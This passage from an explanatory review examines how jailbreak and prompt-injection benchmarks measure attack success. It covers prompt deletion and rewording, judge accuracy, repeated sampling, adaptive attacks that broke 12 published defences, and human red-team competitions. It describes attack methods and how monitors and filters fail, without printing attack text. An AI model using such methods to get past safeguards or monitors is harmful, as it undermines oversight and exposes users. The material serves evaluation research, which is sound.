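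Deleting requests can change a success rate in the opposite direction from rewording them. Suppose a list has 1,000 harmful requests, of which 200 contain sensitive keywords. A model complies with 15% of those 200 and 2.5% of the other 800, so the overall success rate is 5%. Deleting the 200 lowers the rate to 2.5%. If the 200 are instead reworded without changing what they ask for, and the model then complies with 60% of them, the rate rises to 14%.

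| Version of the list | Requests | Harmful answers | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Sensitive requests deleted | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Sensitive requests reworded | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

The model is the same in all three rows. Deleting requests makes it look twice as safe because the deleted requests were the ones it handled worst. Rewording requests makes it look nearly three times as dangerous because the alarming words had been prompting it to refuse. Both testers could accurately call their lists sanitised.

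Deleting sensitive requests doesn't always improve the model's score. If the model had refused all 200 of them, the original rate would have been 2%, and deleting them would have raised it to 2.5%. Golchin and Wetter's results make this plausible for chat models that immediately refuse alarming requests. In SafetyBench, a model chooses an answer rather than helping with anything, so sensitive questions may be harder or easier for other reasons. To find out which, a tester would need results on the deleted questions from at least one model that can be run without a filter.

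Rewording can also remove the harm from a request. If a tester cuts the operational details, the result may be a general question that an encyclopedia answers. Answering it is harmless, but a judge that checks only for refusals will record a successful attack. Some of the political prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues questioned had a similar problem. Anyone who softens a list of prompts therefore needs to check that a full answer to each new request would still be harmful.

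### Items that a model wrote

Language models can also write the test items, which is cheap and avoids exposing anyone's private messages. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) used 566 such items to study attacks on Laya. Laya reads a text, such as a customer's complaint, and assigns a probability to each of several named options instead of writing a reply. Software can act on the result without a person seeing it. An attacker who writes part of the text can try to raise the probability of a particular option.

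One language model wrote and labelled the texts, and a second agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the larger files the items came from. Khan and Akhil P then applied 81 programmed edits to each item. They counted an attack as successful only if Laya had answered correctly before the edit.

They say they don't know how the success rates would change on real text, which would be longer and messier. They expect the ranking of attack types and the contrast between defences to carry over better. They had no real text to test this on, but their results contain some evidence about both the ranking and the contrast.

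The success rates were unstable. For one version of Laya, five families of planted text succeeded on average 30.4% of the time on items like those in its training data, 12.7% on items with an unfamiliar set of 12 options, and 52.0% on items in several languages. A single model wrote all of these items and the rate still varied by a factor of four, so there is little reason to expect any of these figures to hold for real complaints.

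The attack rankings were more consistent, though not perfectly so. Across 45 attacks with a specific target, the rank correlation between the public version of Laya and a version with further training was 0.95. However, this compares two related models on the same items, so it doesn't show whether the rankings would hold for new items. Rankings sometimes differed even between related models. Attacks that falsely claimed a reviewer had confirmed the answer were the most successful family against the public version, with a 62.5% success rate. Against a version with extra training in other languages, their success rate was only 15.1%, well below the rates of two other families that had been about as successful against the public version.

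How effective a defence appears depends on where the test attacks come from. Khan and Akhil P built an input filter using some families of attack and held back others for testing. The filter reduced the success of planted text by 72% for the families used to build it and by 27% for those held back. A benchmark containing only the families used to build the filter would have greatly overstated its effectiveness. The same problem arises whenever developers train or tune a defence on a public list of attacks and then report results on that list.

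Khan and Akhil P also included a kind of control that the rewriting experiment lacked. They split their planted sentences into parts and tested each part alone. On the public version, naming an option without an instruction produced the attacker's choice 22% of the time, while an instruction that named no option did so 5% of the time. This showed that naming the option was the part that mattered for Laya. They make no claim about models that generate text, where the answer could be different.

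### Many prompts from a few seeds

Another inexpensive way to enlarge a list is to have software produce variants of a few hundred starting requests, called seeds. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at IBM that used eight strategies to expand 808 seeds from five data sets into about 15,000 attack prompts.

The variants of a seed are not independent trials. The average family has 15,000/808, or about 18.6, prompts. If the correlation within a family is 0.1, the design effect is

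1 + (18.6 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.76

and the effective sample size is 15,000/2.76, or about 5,400. The 0.1 is an assumption. With the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found for maths problems from shared templates, the 15,000 prompts would be worth about 1,070.

Adding more variants would help less and less. Doubling the list to 30,000 prompts would raise the effective sample size from 5,400 to about 6,500, and it could not exceed 8,080 (808/0.1) however many variants were added. Doubling the number of seeds instead would double the effective sample size.

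The calculation also leaves out the strategies. Prompts built with the same strategy have something in common even when their seeds differ, and there are only eight strategies. This doesn't matter for a claim about only those eight. But if someone treats them as a sample of everything an attacker might try, and prompts sharing a strategy also have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 8/0.1, or 80. A list of 15,000 prompts that is large enough to measure how a model handles the eight known strategies can therefore still be a very small sample for measuring how it handles attacks in general.

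### Renewing the list

Published prompt lists become less useful as developers train on them, so several groups now try to replace the prompts regularly. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automate this with JBDistill. They apply existing jailbreak methods to 200 HarmBench requests, using four small open models as targets, to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They then keep the 500 that worked on the most models. Testers can rerun the process with new models or attacks as they appear.

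The prompts transferred well to ten models that were not used to build the list, with an average success rate of 81.8%, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench requests sent without any attack. Picking 500 prompts at random from the same pool gave 53.1%, so almost half of the improvement over plain HarmBench came from the selection. Zhang and colleagues write that the success rate exceeded 60% on every held-out model, but one of their tables lists 7.0% for Llama3-8B-RR.

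Attacks that succeed against nearly every model can't do much to tell the models apart, as with Kaur's red-team campaigns, so the prompt set with the highest success rate isn't necessarily the most informative. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models, which make 45 pairs, and counted a pair as clearly separated if the two models' 95% intervals didn't overlap. The 500 most successful prompts separated 32 pairs, plain HarmBench 34, and the random selection 39. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn lowered the average success rate to 73.3% and separated 38 pairs.

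Choosing only the most successful prompts also narrowed the list, so the final 500 covered 155 of the 200 original requests. Attacks presumably worked least often on the missing 45, so the 81.8% partly reflects the removal of requests that models tend to refuse. SafetyBench has the opposite problem, since deletion may have removed the questions that models handled worst.

The best evidence for JBDistill is that when Zhang and colleagues built a replacement list that shared no prompts with the first, it put 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. Leaving one family of models out of the construction changed success rates against related held-out models by less than two percentage points. A tester could therefore replace a list that had leaked into training data and still roughly compare new results with old ones. But the replacement used the same requests and jailbreak methods, so new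 wording may not make the test valid again if developers train against those methods.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026 by an industry consortium, relies more on secrecy. Maple and colleagues chose 264 requests from about 12,000 public ones, with 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. They tested the full pool on 12 models and kept requests that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. From these, they favoured requests that most models had answered safely, so that an attack would have safe behaviour to undermine. Two people then made the final choice. The benchmark sends each request to a model both directly and inside known jailbreaks, and the jailbreak prompts remain private.

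Testing each request both directly and under attack improves on lists that report only one rate, because each request serves as its own comparison. On eight open models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for direct requests to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters accounted for nearly all of the increase, rising by an average of about 21 points. These averages imply almost no average change for the five larger models, three of which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

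Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for the odd finding that a jailbreak can make a model safer. The model might not have understood the disguised request, or the judge might have made a mistake. The model might also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, whatever the request. In that case it would be reacting to the surface of the prompt, much as Golchin and Wetter think models react to alarming words. Such a model would do well on this benchmark but could still fail against a new disguise.

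The selection of requests affects the rates here too. Every chosen request had drawn unsafe answers from at least one in six of the screening models, yet the rate for direct requests in the benchmark was 11.08%. Some of the drop is probably because the benchmark tested different models. Some may be chance, because requests chosen for drawing unsafe answers once will tend to draw fewer when retried. The 11.08% comes from a deliberately chosen set of borderline requests, so it isn't an estimate of how often these models give unsafe answers in general.

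One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, was not really unseen. Maple and colleagues had used it to write the prompts for one jailbreak and, with two other models, to choose the most effective settings for all the jailbreaks. They noticed the overlap after running the test, kept the model in, and warn that its increase may be too large. They calculate that dropping the one jailbreak wouldn't change the model's grade, but that wouldn't remove any advantage the other jailbreaks gained from being tuned on the model.

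JBDistill's rate of 81.8% and MLCommons' rate of 18.65% both come from applying known jailbreaks to public requests. The exact cause of the gap is unknown because the models and judges differ, and so do the methods of choosing prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept individual prompts because they had worked, while Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each jailbreak and then applied it to requests that most models had handled safely. Neither rate predicts how often real attackers would succeed.

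Keeping the prompts private makes it harder for developers to train on them. It also stops outsiders from downloading the list, looking for near-copies and changing the wording, as Golchin and Wetter did with AdvBench. MLCommons says that authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions, and so far one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

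## How answers are scored and how often the model is sampled

Two testers can send the same prompts to the same live model and report very different attack success rates because they use different judges or sample a different number of answers per prompt.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The researchers ran eight jailbreak methods on 50 AdvBench requests against three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier that earlier researchers had trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. Finally, a language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the answers using the StrongREJECT scoring guide, which covers whether the tested model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is.

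| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first under keyword matching and last under Qwen3-30B. The rank correlation between these two judges is −0.46 across all eight attacks and −0.18 without the translation attack. Eight attacks are too few to distinguish either figure from zero, but a researcher who used keyword matching to find the strongest attack would have learned little about Qwen3-30B's ranking.

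Some of the disagreement comes from how the three procedures chose among answers when an attack produced several, rather than from the judges themselves. Keyword matching counted an attack as successful if any answer lacked a refusal phrase. For the classifier, a separate scoring model picked the answer to judge, while Qwen3-30B graded every answer and kept the highest score. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the individual answers, so they couldn't measure how often each judge was wrong.

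### What each kind of judge gets wrong

Keyword matching counts any answer without a refusal as help. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers that the model Vicuna gave to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without helping with it.

Text matching can also miss real successes. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used Garak's detectors, which search for set patterns. They warn that a model may do the harmful thing in a form the detector doesn't cover. Some of their attack goals scored 0% because the program that prepared the attack instructions had changed the goal, so the detector searched for behaviour that the attacks no longer asked for.

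A model judge tends to accept answers that merely sound right. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to give a deliberately wrong answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. Five model-based judges called between 57.1% and 95.5% of these answers successful jailbreaks. (Wu and colleagues didn't check that every answer was wrong, so some of those verdicts may have been correct.)

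They also took 137 ordinary how-to guides and made them unworkable by moving at least one step ahead of a step it depended on. A judge using the StrongREJECT scoring guide had accepted 136 of the originals. After the reordering, it changed its verdict on only 1.5% of them, or about two.

Human raters can check meaning and accuracy together, but they disagree with each other. Three annotators reviewed how Wu and colleagues' scoring system handled 63 answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.6% of the time on whether the final score was right, but only 76.5% of the time on whether the system had correctly identified which steps depended on others. The experts in Golchin and Wetter's study were no more consistent. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human raters to detectors, but some of their goals required specialists to tell whether an answer was actually harmful.

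### Precision, recall and the reported rate

Testers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of the answers flagged by the judge that people also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of the harmful answers that the judge flags. F1 combines the two as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and is high only when both are high.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, built an automated attacker that revises its own program according to the judge's scores, so an inaccurate judge would misdirect the whole search. Their judge was a panel of three language models from different companies, which decided by majority vote. They tested the panel on 1,100 human-labeled prompt-and-answer pairs from three public data sets. With the StrongREJECT guide, the panel often flagged answers that discussed a harmful topic without helping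 anyone do harm. Gautam and colleagues replaced the guide with one based on whether the answer gives usable instructions or otherwise enables harm.

| Mean over the three data sets | StrongREJECT guide | New guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 66.5% | 91.3% |
| Recall | 90.6% | 86.0% |
| F1 (out of 100) | 74.5 | 88.2 |

The large gain in precision came with a small loss of recall, so the panel missed 14.0% of harmful answers instead of 9.4%. That trade-off is good for an automated attacker, which might otherwise learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. It is less attractive for a test meant to show that a model is safe, because missing harmful answers makes the model look safer than it is.

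Precision and recall together determine how far a judge distorts the attack success rate:

reported rate = rate according to human labels × recall / precision

With the StrongREJECT guide, the panel had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 46.2% on the 100 pairs from JailbreakBench, so it reported 2.1 times as many successes as the human labels did. On the 500 pairs from JailJudge, its recall was 81.2% and its precision was 89.0%, which made the reported rate 9% too low. The panel and its instructions were the same both times, so no single correction factor would have fixed both results. A correct total also doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. If precision and recall are both 70%, the reported rate will be correct even though three in ten of the flagged answers are harmless.

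A judge also becomes less precise as successful attacks become rarer. The scores on the 500 pairs from WildGuardMix imply that about half of the answers were harmful. With the new guide, the panel caught 80.8% of those and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. If the same panel scored a well-defended model that gives harmful answers only 1% of the time, it would report a rate of about 4.4%, and roughly four in five of its flags would be false alarms. Good results on a balanced validation set are therefore weak evidence that a judge can measure rare harms well.

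### How far rates move under a new judge

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared existing judges on the same set of answers. They ran 11 jailbreak methods on 60 harmful requests against GPT-4o mini, removed the obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. An answer counted as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely. The published scores imply that 73 answers, or 22%, met this standard.

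The last column below follows from each judge's precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | – | – | 22% |
| Refusal keywords, then Llama Guard (a safety filter) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with the StrongREJECT guide | 69.2% | 25.7% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini with HarmBench's instructions | 52.7% | 80.8% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini with JailbreakRadar's instructions | 23.6% | 98.6% | 92% |

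Three of these judges use the same model with different instructions, and their rates range from 8% to 92%. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human labels, is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. The Llama Guard method flagged none of the 330 attacks, yet its accuracy was 77.9% because 257 of them had failed.

Huang and colleagues' own system, JailMeter, removes material unrelated to the request before judging the rest, and was 97.3% accurate. Some of its lead over the older judges arose because it applied the same definition of success as the human labels and they did not.

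A published scoring guide may not achieve its published accuracy when it is reused. The StrongREJECT guide missed about three-quarters of the successes in Huang and colleagues' test, 9.4% in Gautam and colleagues' test, and none in Wu and colleagues' test on 262 human-labeled answers. The three tests used the same guide but differed in the models applying it, the answers being scored and the human standards for success.

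Huang and colleagues then ran the 11 jailbreak methods against 12 Llama and GPT models, scoring the answers with a smaller version of JailMeter. Some methods had substantially lower success rates than their original papers reported. Many of these methods restate or split up the request, so the model can helpfully answer a question that no longer has the original harmful aim. Because Huang and colleagues reran the attacks, differences between target models may also explain part of the drop.

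Wu and colleagues used a new judge, SEAV, to rescore existing multi-step answers that four public data sets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV divides an answer into steps, checks each step against web searches and then checks the order of the steps.

| Data set | Earlier successes checked | Share that SEAV rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
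| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |

If the last three shares applied to every success behind a published rate of 60%, that rate would fall to 47%, 39% or 29%. These figures are only illustrations, because shorter answers might give different results. The design could only lower a rate, because Wu and colleagues didn't re-score the earlier failures to look for missed successes.

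Wu and colleagues describe the rejections as disagreements between judges, not proven errors in the data sets. This caution is sensible, because SEAV accepted 42.2% of the 154 deliberately wrong answers, and 18.2% when it used a different language model, GLM-5.

Much of the movement in scores comes from what testers choose to count. A confident but useless answer to a dangerous request is a failure if the test measures whether a model obeys its developer's policy, but it may do little harm if the test measures how much the model would help a criminal. Wu and colleagues concede that their measure can understate the risk for requests a model should never engage with, such as those about weapons of mass destruction. A tester can report both rates, but switching from one to the other between two versions of a model would make the comparison meaningless.

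### Tool scores and final scores in a tournament

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe three tournaments in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where their system conversed with coding assistants that other teams had hardened against attack. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, gave one score. The final attack success rate also took human annotations into account.

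| Tournament | Static tool | Final rate | Tool score as a share of the final rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.8% | 27.83% | 39% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 34.93% | 82% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 12.29% | 63% |

The final rate was higher every time. One likely reason is that the contest also counted written explanations of how to carry out an attack, which a tool that reads code would miss. The final rate combines both sources, so the difference doesn't show exactly how often the tool and the annotators disagreed about the same conversation.

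The choice of score also changes how much the assistants seem to have improved. Between the first and last tournaments, the tool's score fell by 28%, half the 56% drop in the final rate. The attacks changed over that period too, so neither figure measures the improvement in defences alone.

Horal and colleagues also needed an automatic judge to guide their attacks. They tested three language models on conversations that might contain malicious explanations, half of which people had labelled malicious. The models' precision and recall imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 16% of the conversations malicious, Llama 3.3 70B 40% and Mixtral 8x7B 57%, when the correct figure was 50%.

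### Asking the same question again

A live model's answers vary, so the number of draws affects the result even with a perfect judge. If each answer to a prompt fails with probability q, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k draws is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Sampling a model more often raises the chance of finding a failure, even though the model is no more dangerous. With q at 2%, one draw has a 2% chance of finding a failure, five draws have a 9.6% chance, and 50 draws have a 64% chance, because 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36.

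Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect without any jailbreak by sending 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In their main experiment, the model had given no successful answers to the unchanged requests under any of the three judges. When they drew 100 answers to each request, every request had at least one success under keyword matching, 80% had one under the classifier and 50% had one under Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers also read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, by a standard the team calls subjective.

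The two results are compatible. If every answer had a 0.7% chance of failing, about half of the requests would fail at least once in 100 draws. A test with one answer to each of the 50 requests would still have a 70% chance of finding nothing. (The requests surely differ in difficulty, so 0.7% isn't an estimate of the real rate for any of them.)

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time. A judge accurate enough for single answers may therefore be far too error-prone for picking the worst of 100. Under keyword matching, some recorded successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

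The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, an attack that rewrites the request in up to 25 attempts succeeded on 64% of requests, while a nested-fiction attack with one attempt succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five attempts, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fiction attack rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain its whole decline.

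The formula overestimates how much the fiction attack gains from repeated sampling. If every request had the same 32% chance of success per answer, five independent draws would succeed on 85% of requests, but the observed rate was 66%. This is probably because some requests almost always work and others almost never do, so drawing again from the same request adds less.

This is also why more draws from one prompt can't replace new prompts. Consider two invented models that both give harmful answers 2% of the time on average. The first fails on every prompt 2% of the time. The second always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure with prompts picked at random:

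| Test | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer to one prompt | 2% | 2% |
| 50 answers to one prompt | 64% | 2% |
| One answer to each of 50 prompts | 64% | 64% |

For the second model, the last 49 answers to a single prompt add no information. Testing with new prompts works equally well on both models, but one answer per prompt can't tell them apart, so some prompts have to be repeated. The difference matters in use because an attacker who keeps retrying any prompt will eventually defeat the first model, while an attacker facing the second has to find one of its weak prompts.

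Other settings can also affect the rate. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) on how strongly attack success depends on the settings of the attack, target and judge. That paper recommends, in its full title, reporting the distribution of attack success instead of the rate from a single configuration.

Kaur's example of a missing count is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts were flagged but not how many of the 1,640 answers Anthropic sampled were harmful. Each prompt was sampled five times, and each flagged prompt produced between one and five harmful answers. The total was therefore between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all answers.

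The other 324 prompts may not be safe either. Five clean answers to a prompt are, on their own, compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, since a prompt with that rate would still produce five clean answers 5% of the time. The low failure rate across the whole list makes a rate that high unlikely for most prompts, but can't rule it out for a particular one.

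## Fixed attacks compared with attackers who adapt

Repeated sampling retries the same attack, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them. Under adaptive attack, the rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

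| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Extra wording or markings keep the model to its task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tried; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
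| Hidden checks | The system runs a test that attackers aren't supposed to know about | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, every case tried |

The filter results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some other models held out better.

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Against most of the prompt-injection defences, they ran a search program in which a language model generated attack texts and revised the most promising ones using the defended system's responses, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Against other defences, they trained a model to attack and gave it the original paper's description of the defence. They checked apparent successes by hand because a program rewarded for a high score sometimes raises it without carrying out a real attack.

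The search succeeded more often when the attacking program had details of a defence's design. On one model, it beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% when the program had MELON's paper and code.

The 12 defences leave out an important kind, in which the model must settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text so that planted instructions can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues skipped this kind because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make the system less useful. Still, their finding that 12 particular defences broke doesn't show that every defence does.

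### Static and adaptive results side by side

The clearest comparison comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested two prompt-based defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark with scripted office tools. They report success rates as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones, though the full results vary more than these figures suggest. Each cell below gives the static rate, then the rate under adaptive search.

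| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini and Llama, the static attack got past both defences in more than a fifth of cases, so a tester could have seen a problem without an adaptive attacker.

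GPT-5 Mini is the exception at the other end. Its static rate was 0% with or without a defence, so static attacks can't show whether either defence helps. Under adaptive search, Spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, that drop is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce, although Nasr and colleagues warn that results vary a lot between runs of the search. They conclude that prompt-based defences added no robustness, which fits the other three models better than this one. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

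Nasr and colleagues ran both attacks on 32 combinations of model and defence, counting "no defence" as an option. The static rate was lower than the adaptive rate in every combination, by an average of 72 percentage points. The correlation between the two rates was 0.62, so the static test gave some indication of which combinations were weaker. But it could not distinguish among the twelve combinations with a static rate of 0%, whose adaptive rates ranged from 47% to 89%.

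Part of this gap comes from the number of tries. The static attack was a single template, while the search could make up to 800 attempts. The median number of queries to the first success was much lower, between 13 and 110 depending on the combination. But even 13 tries are an advantage, as the earlier results from repeatedly sampling unchanged requests show.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test and train its own models, compared repetition with adaptation directly. In one experiment, an attacking model made a number of independent tries against a target. In another, the same attacker made its tries one after another and saw the result of each. More tries raised the success rate in both, but for the same number of queries the attacker that saw its results did better, and its lead grew as the number of queries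 rose. The models and tasks were different from those in the AgentDojo comparison, so these experiments don't show how much of the 72 points came from repetition and how much from adaptation.

### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote the text that an agent would read in a tool's output, watched what the agent did, and tried again. They succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none.

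"People succeeded" means that at least one participant got through at least once. This is a low bar when a crowd is trying.

The share of individual submissions that worked was much lower, and it varied enormously. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded, or one in 500. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% did. Both systems count as broken. (Five of the published rates are 0.0%, which sits oddly with the claim that competitors beat every challenge. Rounding may explain some of them. The competition also required the agent to finish the user's own task, whereas the paper's main results count any attack that reached the attacker's goal.)

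The submission rates are a poor way to judge the defences. Each defended system had an undefended version with the same model and task, which gives 30 pairs. In 17 of them, submissions succeeded *more* often against the defended system. One of these is Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 28.8% of submissions succeeded against the undefended version. The defences probably didn't cause most of these higher rates. Participants chose which systems to focus on and could reuse a text that had worked elsewhere. They also earned more points for shorter texts, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations.

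### Worst cases and everyday rates

Nasr and colleagues tested the worst case by searching for at least one attack that works. Finding one doesn't determine the everyday failure rate, which is an average over the attacks people actually send.

Suppose that a defence stops 99% of copied attacks and 5% of adaptive ones, roughly as in the headline comparison. If a is the share of real attacks that are adaptive, then

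everyday rate = a × 95% + (1 − a) × 1%

The rate is 1.9% if one attack in a hundred is adaptive and 19.8% if one in five is. Nobody has published a value for a, the share of attacks that are adaptive, and estimating it would take a large sample of real attack traffic. The static rate of 1% comes from one template on one model, so it doesn't measure the rate in everyday use.

Whether the worst case or the average matters more depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. The worst case is close to the right measure if a single injection would expose a password, or if an attacker can reuse one text against every customer of a product. The average matters more to an operator worried mainly about casual mischief. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call useful against unsophisticated attacks. But PIGuard, which had the lowest adaptive success rate of the four filters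 on Gemini, also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Failed attacks are informative too if a positive control shows that the attacker is strong. The search program succeeded in every scenario on undefended Gemini and Llama, so its failures on GPT-5 Mini are stronger evidence than the failures of a static template that scored 30% and 35%.

### A defence that improved and still failed

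Most of the 12 defences failed so completely that the study couldn't show a partial improvement. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, found a partial improvement when they trained GPT-5-Mini to follow OpenAI's ranking of instruction sources. They paid 127 people to attack the model before and after the training. A typical task gave the model a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program checked whether its answer broke the rule.

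Each person received ten assignments, each pairing one system with one kind of rule, and could revise an attack as often as they liked. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

| System | Assignments | Average attempts per assignment | Assignments that succeeded | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini before training | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
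| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the success rate per attempt by nearly three-quarters. The success rate per assignment fell by two-thirds, even though people made more attempts against the trained model. The monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each answer for broken rules, may have helped further, but the drop from 11.7% to 7.1% is small enough to be due to chance.

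The model still failed in 11.7% of assignments. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.4% per attempt would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 173 attempts. They aren't quite independent, because 52 independent attempts at that rate would produce a success 19% of the time, more often than was measured. Successes probably clustered in rules that were easier to break or among more skilled people, so the risk from a persistent attacker depends a good deal on who the attacker is and what they want.

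Guo and colleagues also tested the model on a fixed set of attacks from a human red-teaming campaign. The trained model did significantly better there too, so both the static and adaptive tests showed that training helped, though they consider the adaptive test more realistic. Static results alone can also make further testing seem unnecessary. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, for example, attack success fell from 56% to 0%. Those attacks target agents with tools, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the human results.

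The static tests were misleading about the monitor in the opposite way. On fixed attacks, adding safeguards such as the monitor to the trained model improved robustness only a little relative to the capability lost, and some safeguards reduced both. Guo and colleagues then trained an attacking model against the same target, which they kept unchanged. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, but the monitor slowed that climb considerably. A company that relied on the fixed attacks might have removed the monitor as useless.

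OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and most of the rules are artificial because a program had to be able to check them. Keeping a PIN secret is a reasonable stand-in for keeping a password secret, but a weaker one for refusing to help with a weapon, where people would disagree about what counts as a failure.

### Whether programs can replace people

Paying 127 people to attack a model, or drawing 500 to a competition, is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version. A program that attacked as well as people do would solve this problem. Four comparisons provide evidence on whether such a program exists, and each supports a different answer.

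In the AgentDojo study, people and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. People broke all 29, while the search broke 69% within its 800 queries. People also needed fewer queries collectively.

The contest was lopsided, though, because a crowd of sometimes several hundred people competed against a single run of the program with no restart. Nasr and colleagues say that the search would probably gain a lot from several independent runs. The search did respectably against individuals. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. An average participant would be a poor measure of what people can do, because people spread their effort unevenly and many submissions probably came from beginners.

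Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, appear to show a smaller gap between human-written jailbreaks and automated attacks. They compared human-written prompts with the output of three automated methods on four older models. Average success rates were 3.63% for the human-written prompts, 4.75% for GCG, 3.33% for AutoDAN and 3.00% for TAP.

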